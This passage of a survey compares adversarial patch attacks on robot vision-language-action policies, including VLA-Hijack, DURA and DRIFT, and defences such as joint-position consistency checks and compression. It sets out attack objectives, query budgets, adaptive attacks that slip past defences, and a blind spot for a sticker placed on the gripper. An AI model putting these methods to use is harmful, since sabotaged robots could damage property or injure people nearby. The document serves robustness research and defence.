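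A patch made using one visual encoder can transfer almost completely to policies that share that encoder. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. The patch was made using only a public visual encoder and six images from one task. It covered 6.5% of the combined camera input, or about 13% of the third-person view. Success on LIBERO fell from 97.65% to zero for FastWAM, and to between 1% and 1.5% for two versions of DreamWAM. With random patches, all three policies stayed above 80%.

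### Patches placed under objects

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used FastWAM as the surrogate for attacks on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Two of the authors had also worked on UPA-RFAS.

Liu, Lin and colleagues use a 25-centimetre square patch that lies flat under an object the robot has to move. The simulator draws the patch in the correct perspective for both cameras and hides any part that is behind something else. The score measures how much the patch changes FastWAM's internal features just before they become an action. Liu, Lin and colleagues also remade UPA-RFAS patches on FastWAM and put them in the same places. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

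| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS, remade | Object-associated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (the surrogate) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 48.75 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 81.0 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 66.25 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.25 | 49.0 | 24.25 |

π0 now does worse than OpenVLA-OFT, the reverse of the order in the two earlier comparisons, and worse even than the surrogate. With OpenVLA as the surrogate, UPA-RFAS patches had left π0 at 83.5% or more. Made on FastWAM and placed under objects, they cut it to 49%. The new placement accounts for part of the difference, as a random patch there already costs π0 about 17 points. Still, a ranking that reverses when the surrogate and placement change is weak evidence about what training data does for a policy.

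TAPDreamer patches remade for the same test show how much transfer between policies depends on a shared encoder. With these patches, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 84.75% and π0's was 74.5%, both within 3 percentage points of the rate with a random patch.

Placement made a large difference. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the object-associated patch to the centre of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24.25% to 50%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 49.25% to 75.25%. In tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second object. The robots nearly always failed these tasks, but in 87% of the failures they had moved the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which part of a task to disrupt without making a new patch.

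### Attacks that need only the robot's responses

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can still experiment on the victim policy itself. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* describes such an attack on π0 and RDT, using a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. At each step, the attacker's program changes the pattern slightly in two opposite ways, runs the robot with both versions and adjusts the pattern towards the more harmful one. In simulated tasks on a clean table, the finished ball lowered the success rate by 32 percentage points for RDT and 40 for π0. With clutter and changing light, π0's success rate fell from about 36% to 2%.

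The comparison was with no ball, so some of the loss may come from having an extra object on the table. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because balls optimised with only one part of the score lowered success on a clean table by as little as 8 points for RDT and 12 points for π0. The attack worked on RDT even though it had been trained on 46 data sets covering many robots.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack that also works without gradients. The attacker sends the policy images and instructions, reads the actions it returns and tries to steer them towards a chosen action, such as staying still. The search starts from an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to keep the patch looking natural. Each update tries 2,048 variations of the picture and favours those that bring the robot's actions closest to the target, so 100 updates require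 204,800 queries. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, that would take at least nine hours on one graphics card.

| Policy | Failures without a patch (%) | With an ordinary picture (%) | With a DURA patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
| π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100 |

A UPA-RFAS patch made on another policy caused π0-FAST to fail only 26% of the time, barely more than an ordinary picture did. A patch tuned to π0-FAST's own actions made every attempt fail, so the low failure rate with the first patch doesn't show that the policy is well protected. The "π0" in Xu and colleagues' comparison may also have been π0-FAST, as its failure rates without a patch suggest. If so, the policy that looked most robust in their comparison failed more often than OpenVLA here.

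Limiting the number of queries would make DURA less effective. Han and colleagues measured a failure rate of 49% with 12,800 queries, a sixteenth of the full budget. They also printed a patch and tested it on a real Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

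## Patches that imitate the robot's own arm

Wang and colleagues attributed the arm-like look of some of their patches to narrow training data, and Xu and colleagues broadly agreed. In *VLA-Hijack* (May 2026), Fu, Jiang and colleagues argue instead that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that looks like an arm gives it a false starting point. If they are right, the weakness comes from how these policies work, and training on more robots might not remove it.

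### A false starting point

OpenVLA's actions are relative, so each one moves the gripper a small distance from its current position. Suppose a cup stands 20 centimetres to the right of the gripper, and a patch lies 10 centimetres beyond the cup. A policy that mistakes the patch for its gripper will move left when it should move right. The patch stays still, so the next image shows the same apparent gap and the policy repeats the mistake. This would produce the steady drift that does the most damage over a whole task.

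Fu and colleagues base their account on attention maps. Without a patch, the maps highlight the target object and the robot's arm. With a UADA patch, attention splits between the real arm and the patch. They concluded that the older attacks were weaker because the real arm competed with the imitation for attention. They designed their own attack to weaken the real arm's features as well as give arm features to the patch.

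### Weakening one arm and adding another

The first part starts from the attention $S$ in the last layer of the visual encoder. Each cell of the image gets a weight $W_i$, which is larger where attention is stronger:

$$W_i = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \cos(z_i, z'_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the features of cell $i$ without the patch, and $z'_i$ is its features with the patch. Minimising the second expression makes these features as different as possible, especially in cells with large weights. Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, so the weights range from 1 to 3.

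The second part gives the patch the features of an arm in two ways. One uses a text encoder to turn terms such as "robot", "arm", "claw" and "end-effector" into features, then rewards each cell of the patch for resembling the terms closest to it. The other uses a segmentation model to outline the real arm in a clean picture, averages the features inside the outline to get a prototype, and rewards the patch's cells for resembling that prototype.

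The complete objective adds the two parts:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$ alternates between words and images every five rounds, because the two can require conflicting changes to the same pixels. The optimisation ran for 500 rounds of 50 updates each, and the finished patch covered 5% of the image.

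### Twelve victims

Fu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, using a separate version of each model for every LIBERO suite. CronusVLA bases its actions on several successive camera images instead of one. In the main test, they made a patch using the base OpenVLA and real photographs from BridgeData V2, then used it in simulation. The table gives average failure rates in per cent, from 500 rollouts per suite.

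| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Random noise | 31.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| Plain picture of an arm | 50.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| UADA, components 1–3 | 35.9 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 18.7 |
| TMA, components 1–7 | 40.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8 | 73.5 | 17.8 | 63.7 |

The overall average of 63.68% combines very different results. OpenVLA failed almost every time, while CronusVLA failed only about 8 percentage points more often than it did with noise. UniVLA failed in 83% to 100% of attempts on three suites but in only 17.8% on Goal.

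OpenVLA and UniVLA are both built on Prismatic-7B, so the weakness Fu and colleagues found might come from that shared base model rather than be common to all VLA policies. Fu and colleagues do not explain CronusVLA's low failure rates. These may be low because a policy that receives several images can use the fact that the patch, unlike a real arm, never moves.

The older attacks look surprisingly weak in this comparison. UADA raised OpenVLA's failure rate only 4 percentage points above noise. With the same base model and data set, Wang and colleagues reported an average failure rate of 57% in the 2024 version of their study and 100% in the conference version. They optimised for 2,000 rounds of six images each, whereas Fu and colleagues used 500 rounds of four, so the older attacks may not have reached full strength in the comparison.

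A second test is fairer to UADA. Fu and colleagues made patches on OpenVLA's Spatial version with simulated images, and UADA caused 97% of OpenVLA's attempts to fail. VLA-Hijack still transferred much better to UniVLA, making it fail 74% of the time, compared with 18% for UADA. Fu and colleagues did not compare VLA-Hijack with EDPA or UPA-RFAS, which also work on features.

### A plain picture of an arm

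The unoptimised picture of an arm did more damage on average than any of the eight older attacks made from real photographs. Fu and colleagues take this to confirm that all VLA policies rely on the features of a robot arm.

The results for individual policies don't support such a general claim. OpenVLA's failure rate was 18 points higher with the picture than with noise, but the difference was only 3 points for UniVLA and less than 1 point for CronusVLA. Even for OpenVLA, some of the arm picture's effect could come from adding any recognisable object to the scene. The test had no picture of another object as a control, and Han and colleagues found that an ordinary picture also made OpenVLA fail more often.

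### Which part does the damage?

When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression part, the attack on UniVLA became little better than older attacks. Removing either the words or the image prototype weakened the attack less. They conclude that a fake arm works only if the real arm disappears from the policy's features.

But the suppression part rewards changes anywhere in the scene, not just on the arm. Its weights come from attention, which also highlights the target object, and every cell has a weight of at least 1. Suppose the arm covers 20 of 256 cells, each with the maximum weight of 3, and the rest have a weight of 1. The arm then accounts for 60 of the total weight of 296, or about 20%.

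Wang, Xu and Li found that the features changed across much of the image, and they suggest that it may be difficult to suppress the arm's features without disturbing others. VLA-Hijack could therefore work largely by general disruption, as EDPA does, with the arm disguise adding to the effect. Running the suppression part alone, without words or prototype, would show how much the disguise adds, but Fu and colleagues removed the words and the prototype only one at a time. Halving the weight of the disguise lowered UniVLA's average failure rate from 74% to 64%, so the disguise probably helps. However, these figures come from 400 rollouts per setting, and patches can vary from one optimisation run to the next.

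The finished patches show joints, metallic surfaces and grippers. This resemblance is weaker evidence than the resemblance in the earlier studies, because the attack explicitly rewards arm features.

### Does a policy need to see its arm?

An attention map shows which parts of an image a network draws information from, but that information may have little effect on the network's output. Testing whether it does requires changing the image and seeing whether the robot still completes its task.

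Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, did this by painting over parts of the picture with background. Removing the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's average success by 69.4 points, while removing the target object lowered it by 47.8. Removing the target object did the most harm to π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 76.5 and 60.3 points. π0.5 also did much worse when the gripper was painted over, but still did fairly well when the gripper stayed visible and the rest of the arm was painted over. These results support the self-location account for OpenVLA and suggest that, for π0.5, the gripper matters more than the rest of the arm. But a picture without a robot is very unlike the training images, which may explain part of the losses.

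In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) kept the simulated Panda's gripper in view in LIBERO but made it look like a different gripper, the OnRobot 2FG7, without changing its physical behaviour. In a separate test, they replaced the arm with a UR5e and kept the Panda gripper. The table gives the number of successes in 120 attempts for OpenVLA, π0.5 and three other policies.

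| Robot | OpenVLA | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Panda | 96 | 108 | 116 | 113 | 116 |
| Panda with the look of another gripper | 2 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 40 |
| UR5e arm with the Panda gripper | 37 | 88 | 106 | 99 | 98 |

Changing only the gripper's appearance made OpenVLA and π0.5 fail almost every time. Replacing the arm did far less harm to every policy except OpenVLA, which again depended on the whole robot. The 2FG7 is also longer, so its visible fingertips extended 42 millimetres beyond the surfaces that touched the object. A policy that judges its position by its fingertips would misjudge the distance, as the self-location account predicts. But the policies may simply have failed to recognise an unfamiliar gripper.

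A policy can learn to work without a detailed view of its gripper. In *Cloak* (2026), developers masked the gripper in the wrist camera's images during training, and the policy then completed a task with an arm and gripper it had never seen. Policies therefore need to see the gripper clearly partly because of how developers train them.

### Joint positions do not solve the problem

If the only problem were finding the arm, policies that receive readings from sensors in the joints should be fairly safe.

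Policies that receive the robot's joint positions are still vulnerable. π0 receives them, but VLA-Hijack patches that Wang, Xu and Li optimised for it cut its average success from 92% to 21%. EDPA and UPA-RFAS patches made in the same way did far less harm. π0.5 also receives the robot's joint state, and it was among the policies that failed when Hwang and colleagues changed the gripper's appearance.

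One reason may be how policies take in this information. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 writes the readings into its text prompt, while OpenVLA-OFT adds them to the language model's input as a separate item. *GeoProp* (2026) notes that most designs reduce the robot's state to a single summary with no link to places in the image. The policy has to learn from data where in the image an arm with those joint positions should appear. In ordinary demonstrations, the readings and the picture always agree, so the policy never has to learn which to rely on when they conflict.

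The failures could also mean that many patches work in some other way. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that a patch did far more damage under the target object than at the centre of the table. A patch that imitates the arm should mislead a policy wherever it appears, so the policy's view of the object must matter too.

Effective patches do not have to look like arms to people, as UPA-RFAS and the natural-looking DURA patches show. This need not contradict the imitation account, because a pattern can produce arm-like features in the encoder even when people see no arm in it. Wang, Xu and Li measured how closely the features at the patch resembled those of a robot, and found strong robot-like features for UADA patches and a similar effect for UPA-RFAS.

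### Opposite predictions for training on more robots

Suppose an arm's features have a shared part, which comes from having rigid segments, joints and a gripper, and an individual part, which comes from its colour and proportions. A policy trained on one arm can rely equally on both, in which case a patch that reproduces only the shared part produces half the response of a real arm. After training on ten arms, the individual parts no longer help the policy find an arm, so it relies on the shared part and the same patch produces the full response.

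In this way, more varied data could make an arm-like patch more effective. Under the overfitting explanation, by contrast, a patch based on one robot should have little effect on a policy trained on data from many.

Some results suggest that the policies respond to robot arms in general, not only to the arm they were fine-tuned on. VLA-Hijack patches made from photographs of a WidowX were about as damaging to policies fine-tuned on a simulated Panda as patches made from pictures of the Panda. The failure rates were 99.8% and 99.9% for OpenVLA, and 73.5% and 73.6% for UniVLA. But the choice of arm would also matter little if the attack works mainly by general disruption. π0 learned from several kinds of robot and was still vulnerable both to these patches and to a plain picture of an extra arm, but it too was fine-tuned on the Panda alone.

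Hwang and colleagues' results are more consistent with overfitting. A policy that had learned a general concept of a gripper should cope with a new one, but π0.5 did not, despite its varied pretraining. Fine-tuning on a single robot may have made it dependent on that robot's appearance.

The explanations are compatible, since a policy may need to find its arm by sight and also have learned only one arm's appearance. Training on more robots would then fix only the second weakness. To measure both, researchers could train one model on a single arm and another on several arms doing the same tasks in the same scenes, then test each with white-box patches optimized against it and with pictures of familiar and unfamiliar arms. If self-location is the main problem, the model trained on several arms should still be vulnerable, and a picture of an unfamiliar arm should harm it at least as much as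 it harms the single-arm model.

Like scenes with several robots, training pictures with false arms pasted in would require a policy to learn which visible arm is its own.

### Checking the picture against the joints

Wang and colleagues proposed rejecting any apparent joint that appears in a physically impossible place. In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Li tested a stronger version of the idea, which uses the robot's own sensors. Their program combines the joint readings with the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate which cells of the image should contain the wrist and gripper. It then scores how robot-like the features of every cell are, compared with features collected from clean images, and measures how far the robot-like cells lie from where they should be:

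$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

$\pi_k$ is cell $k$'s share of the total robot-likeness, and $d_k$ is its distance from the nearest cell where the robot should appear. If all the robot-likeness is in the right place, $D$ is zero. If 10% of it is on a patch ten cells away, $D$ is about 3.2 cells. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program blocks the encoder from using the cells that contribute most to the mismatch, one at a time, until $D$ falls far enough or the program reaches a limit.

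The policy needs no retraining. With thresholds set on random noise patches, the check detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, and falsely flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images, respectively. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, in per cent.

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, with the check | π0, no defence | π0, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 68 | 92 | 92 |
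| VLA-Hijack | 2 | 62 | 21 | 89 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| Picture of an extra arm | 4 | 60 | 45 | 83 |

On a real WidowX arm controlled by OpenVLA, the robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The high detection rates support the idea that these patches create or move robot-like features. The recovery is weaker evidence for this, because blocking the patch's cells should help however the patch works.

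Wang, Xu and Li also tried an adaptive attack, adding $D$ to UADA's objective so that the patch would avoid detection. Patches that avoided detection did little more harm than noise. This is encouraging, but they tested the adaptive attack only with UADA, on OpenVLA and one LIBERO suite.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used joint positions differently. Its defence finds places that attract unusually strong attention, gives less weight to those where the arm should be, and tests small edits to the rest of the image. It raised OpenVLA's success rate under UADA from zero to 52.9%. Without the reduced weight for the arm, the rate was still 50.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce over 240 rollouts. The robot's geometry still helped to screen the suspicious regions in both versions, but most of the benefit evidently came from other parts of the defence, since success fell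 to 4.2% when it could not keep and reuse its earlier edits.

A check on the arm's position cannot catch every patch. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attack could change how the policy represents an object without changing the arm's features. They also kept the patch at least one cell away from the arm in their placement tests. A sticker on the gripper itself would put robot-like features exactly where the program expects them, in cells it never blocks.

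## Patches aimed at how π0 and π0.5 generate actions

π0's reputation for robustness comes partly from tests that involved no patches. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, subjected policies to 17 kinds of disturbance on LIBERO, including noisy motors, degraded camera images, pushes against the arm and reworded instructions. π0 succeeded in 62.6% of attempts on average, and OpenVLA in 34.4%. π0 normally has the higher success rate anyway (96% in these tests), but that doesn't explain the whole gap. If OpenVLA's usual 76.5% applies here, the disturbances cost it about 55% of the tasks it normally solves and cost π0 about 35%.

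The advantage was uneven across the six disturbances to the camera image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every pixel | 51.4 | 0.8 |
| A tenth of the pixels turned black or white | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 59.3 |
| Changed colours | 61.7 | 31.0 |
| Image rotated by up to 20 degrees | 73.3 | 22.3 |
| Image shifted by up to 15% | 74.6 | 42.9 |

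π0-FAST came within 5.1 points of π0 overall. The two policies share a vision-language model, so Guo and colleagues credit the difference to flow matching. Most of the 28-point gap between π0 and OpenVLA must then have other causes, such as the training data, the wrist camera or the underlying model. On a real arm, more data helped. When the number of demonstrations of one task rose from 25 to 100, π0's success rate under disturbances went from 37.5% to 65%. The extra demonstrations all came from the same robot, though, so this says little about training on more robots.

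Guo and colleagues did not optimise any of these image changes against the policies they tested. In August 2026, Tae and Lee argued that π0's apparent robustness to attacks was "largely illusory", because earlier attacks had not accounted for how it generates actions. Their attack, DRIFT, targets that process directly.

### From noise to an action in ten steps

To train a flow-matching policy, developers take a chunk of actions $A$ from a demonstration and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

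$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The superscript $\tau$ marks a stage between 0 and 1 and is not a power. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The straight line from the noise to the chunk has the direction $A - \epsilon$ all the way along, and the network learns to predict this direction from the mixture and the observation $o$ (the images, the instruction and the joint positions):

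$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\|v_{\theta}(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2\,\right]$$

Black and colleagues gave the noisier mixtures extra weight in π0's training. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated chunk. Starting from fresh noise, the policy repeats this update ten times:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v_{\theta}(A^{\tau},o)$$

If the noise for one number in the chunk is −0.5 and the right value is 0.5, the correct direction is 1. Each step adds 0.1, so the number reaches 0.5 after ten steps.

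π0 processes the images once per chunk and reuses the stored result at all ten steps. A patch in view can therefore influence every step, whichever step the attacker had in mind when optimising it.

### How a first error changes the later steps

Suppose a patch reverses the direction in the first step, from 1 to −1, and has no effect after that. The number is now −0.6 when it should be −0.4, a gap of 0.2. The second step starts from the wrong place, so the network may predict a different direction there too. If $e_k$ is the gap after step $k$, and $c$ describes how strongly the predicted direction depends on the current value, then

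$$e_{k+1} = (1+0.1\,c)\,e_k$$

With $c = 0$, the gap stays at 0.2 and the final value is 0.3. With $c = 1$, the gap grows by 10% in each of the nine remaining steps and ends at 0.47, so the final value is 0.03. With $c = -1$, the gap shrinks to 0.08 and the action is nearly right.

Whether an early error matters therefore depends on what the network has learned. If only one action were plausible, the predicted direction would point straight at it from any starting point, and the last step would remove any remaining error. When several actions are plausible, an early error can do lasting harm. For example, a gripper command can end at "open" or "closed". The first steps may determine which, and the later steps then continue toward that outcome even if the patch caused it.

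Tae and Lee measured the effect by applying the patch at one step and using the clean image at the other nine. When they applied it at an early step, the gap first shrank and then grew about threefold. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) had already described this kind of growth in *FlowHijack*, but they used it for a backdoor, which an attacker plants by retraining the policy.

The growth could in principle be a side effect of taking only ten large steps, since a large step can overshoot and enlarge an error that smaller steps would reduce. Rautela (2026), in *One Trajectory, Two Requirements*, looked for this effect in π0.5 with 30 ordinary inputs from ten LIBERO tasks and did not find it in any of the directions sampled. In a case that Rautela computed in full, small errors near the end of the process shrank in 319 of 320 independent directions. An early error evidently does not simply keep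 growing until the end. However, Rautela measured tiny errors at separate moments, on images without a patch, so the results don't rule out the temporary growth that Tae and Lee saw in the middle of the process.

### Why attacking one step works better than attacking several

DRIFT looks for the patch that most changes the network's first predicted direction:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{o,\epsilon}\left[\,\big\|v_{\theta}(\epsilon,o^{+})-v_{\theta}(\epsilon,o)\big\|^2\,\right]$$

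Here $o^{+}$ is the observation with the patch $\delta$ pasted in, and both predictions start from the same noise. Tae and Lee put the patch at the bottom centre of the wrist image, over the gripper, and left the third-person image clean. They updated the patch's pixels 500 times on one graphics card, using 696 wrist images from the Spatial suite.

They also made patches aimed at each of the other nine steps. A patch aimed at any one of the first six steps made π0 fail nearly every task, while a patch aimed at any of the last four had almost no effect. All of these patches were in view at all ten steps, so the difference came from the step used in the optimisation. Attacking the first step takes the least computation because the attacker's program doesn't have to run any earlier steps.

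Aiming at several early steps together weakened the attack. The table gives relative attack success on π0, in per cent.

| Steps attacked | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| First three | 73.8 | 59.4 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| First five | 72.3 | 67.0 | 95.3 | 84.1 | 79.7 |

Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. Each step has its own gradient, and the attacker's program adds them up. Suppose that for one pixel the first step's gradient is +3 and the tenth step's is −4. The sum is −1, so the program darkens the pixel, although disturbing the first step requires brightening it. DRIFT's updates use only the sign of each value, so even a small negative sum changes the pixel by the full amount in the wrong direction for the first step.

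The gradients of the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. To measure how much the gradients cancelled overall, Tae and Lee divided the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the individual lengths. This ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. It was 0.94 for the first three steps, 0.88 for the first five and 0.45 for all ten.

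They then repeated the attacks with PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another. Relative attack success rose from 92% to 100% with three steps and from 77% to 100% with five, which is good evidence for the explanation. But with all ten steps it rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so either PCGrad left much of the conflict in place or something else also weakens the attack. Results also vary a good deal between runs, since three steps without PCGrad gave 92% here and 77.5% in the main comparison.

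### Results on π0 and π0.5

Tae and Lee ran 100 rollouts per suite for each patch and repeated every attack with three random seeds. Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95% of attempts on average and π0.5 in 97.3%. The table gives relative attack success as a percentage. The last column gives the normalised action discrepancy, which here is the difference from the action the same policy would have produced without the patch.

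| Policy | Patch | Width in pixels | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average | Action discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Random noise | 32 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| π0 | UADA | 32 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| π0 | EDPA | 64 | 23.1 | 28.2 | 18.7 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| π0 | DRIFT | 32 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 8.5 |
| π0.5 | Random noise | 64 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
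| π0.5 | UADA | 64 | 34.7 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 3.9 |
| π0.5 | EDPA | 64 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| π0.5 | DRIFT | 64 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 20.0 |

A patch covering 2% of one camera's image almost completely stops π0 from completing tasks, despite its varied training data, its pretraining on wrist images and a clean third-person view. A noise patch of the same size in the same place caused only 3.7% of tasks to fail, so covering the gripper doesn't explain the effect. The DRIFT patches were made from Spatial images alone but worked just as well on the other three suites, so they did not depend on particular tasks or objects.

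The comparison with the older attacks is less clear. Tae and Lee gave every attack 500 updates, which isolates the effect of the objective, but the older attacks may not have reached full strength. Wang and colleagues had used 100,000 updates for UADA, and Xu and colleagues had used 50,000 for EDPA.

UADA's scores on π0.5 also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 30 to 47 points depending on the suite. An average near 33% with that much variation would be consistent with one patch in three making nearly every attempt fail and the other two doing almost nothing. An attacker could make several patches and keep the best. Earlier attacks may therefore have looked weak not only because they ignored the ten-step process, but also because they used too little optimisation and too few tries.

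### A gripper that closes too early

Tae and Lee tracked the arm through five Spatial tasks to see how π0 failed. Normally the gripper stayed open until it reached the bowl and closed at around step 46. With the patch in view, it always closed within the first seven steps, after 3.8 steps on average. The arm kept moving and ended about 41 centimetres from where it started, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

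This helps explain how a modest action discrepancy can make every attempt fail. An action has seven components, so a completely wrong gripper command adds about 14 percentage points to the average discrepancy even if the other six are correct. DRIFT's 8.5% on π0 could come largely from closing the gripper at the wrong time. This also fits the idea that the first steps determine which of two outcomes occurs, though Tae and Lee did not test that directly.

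In one of the five tasks, they also measured how much the model attended to each part of the wrist image when processing the word "bowl". The area under the patch received 1.7% of that attention without the patch and 28% to 33% with it. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar shift in OpenVLA with a patch in the corner of its image, so two quite different attacks on different policies both pull attention away from the rest of the scene.

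### Faint patches and compressed images

A DRIFT patch doesn't have to be brightly coloured. Tae and Lee limited how far each colour value could move from a plain grey starting patch. A limit of 5% of the full brightness range, about 13 of 255 levels, kept relative attack success at 8.2% or below. Doubling the limit to 10% raised relative attack success to 97%. A patch made only of greys, which blends in with the dark gripper, needed about twice as large a change but could also reach 100%.

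Because the threshold is so sharp, a policy can look almost immune to one attack when a slightly stronger one would stop it completely. A test at a single patch size or strength can therefore be a poor measure of how well protected a policy is.

Strong JPEG compression blocked much of the attack. At a quality setting of 75 or higher, DRIFT still reduced π0's success rate by 75% to 100% on Spatial and Object. At about 50 or lower, the reduction was at most 12% on Spatial, Goal and Object, and 16% to 21% on Long. Without a patch, π0 still performed fairly well on compressed images, succeeding in 71% to 100% of attempts.

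Tae and Lee then ran an adaptive attack that included the compression when optimising the patch. At quality 50, this raised relative attack success from 2% to 28.7%. Compression evidently makes the attack harder, but a longer search might find better patches.

The compression results also raise doubts about whether a printed patch would work. DRIFT seems to rely on fine detail, which a printer or a slightly blurred camera could lose. Tae and Lee tested it only in simulation, pasting the patch into the image at a fixed spot. This is more realistic for a wrist camera than for a third-person camera, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a sticker on the gripper would stay in roughly the same part of the image. But changing light and reflections would still alter the sticker's colours. The attack also requires the victim model's weights.

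### Faint changes to the whole image

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked π0.5 by faintly changing every pixel of the camera image. They compute a new change each time the policy receives a new image, which is every five actions. Like other whole-image attacks, this is less practical than a sticker because the attacker must control the camera's data.

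The attack rewards changes to both the final actions and the directions the model predicts while generating them. Pan and colleagues compared it with a version that rewards only changes to the final actions. Both versions used 40 updates per image, and π0.5 took five flow-matching steps instead of its usual ten. The table shows by how many percentage points each version lowered the success rate on the study's main Spatial task.

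| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Final actions only | Final actions and directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 87 | 91 |
| 1 | 17 | 38 |

Random noise within the largest limit had no effect. The attack was weaker on two other Spatial tasks, where a limit of 2 caused drops of 35 and 47 points and a limit of 1 caused almost no drop.

These results support Tae and Lee's claim that the steps between noise and action are a useful target, at least when the attacker can change very little. But an attacker doesn't always need to target those steps. With a limit of 3, attacking only the final actions made π0.5 fail almost every time. UADA, which has the same kind of objective, did much less damage on average, but it had to find one small pattern that works in every image.

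Pan and colleagues got better results by using all the steps, whereas DRIFT did best with one. Both findings could hold, because a change made for a single image doesn't have to work on hundreds of others, and Pan and colleagues added the directions to an objective that already measured the final actions.

### What remains of π0.5's advantage

π0.5 does seem harder to attack than π0. Tae and Lee used a patch 64 pixels wide on π0.5, which covers four times the area of the 32-pixel patch that was enough for π0. They write that π0.5 required the larger size, but they give no result for a 32-pixel patch optimised on π0.5, so the size of the difference is unclear.

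Patches also transferred less well to π0.5. A 32-pixel patch made on π0 lowered π0.5's task success by only 0.4%, and a 64-pixel one lowered it by 8.9%. A 64-pixel patch made on π0.5 lowered π0's task success by 24.7%. Some of this damage may come from the size of the patch rather than its pattern. Random noise at 64 pixels lowered π0.5's success by 6.5%, so the pattern from π0 added very little. There is no 64-pixel noise result for π0, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern from π0.5 contributed.

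The asymmetry could also come from differences between the patches rather than between the policies. DRIFT changed π0.5's actions more than twice as much as it changed π0's, although the patch used on π0.5 was also larger. A patch that strong may have more effect on any related policy, even if π0 is no more vulnerable than π0.5.

π0.5's training data are more varied than π0's, so its apparent advantage is what the diversity hypothesis predicts. But the two policies differ in several other ways. π0 learned flow matching throughout its training, whereas, according to *π0.5*, the newer model's developers added the part that performs it only in a second stage, starting from random weights. π0.5 also receives joint positions as text and learned from web images and subtask descriptions. Any of these could change how strongly a patch affects the first predicted direction.

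The additional data come from new homes, other robots and web images. Even if these data explain the advantage, the web images might matter more than the data from other robots. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 without some of these sources, but compared them on household tasks, not on resistance to patches.

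## Patching one camera view or both

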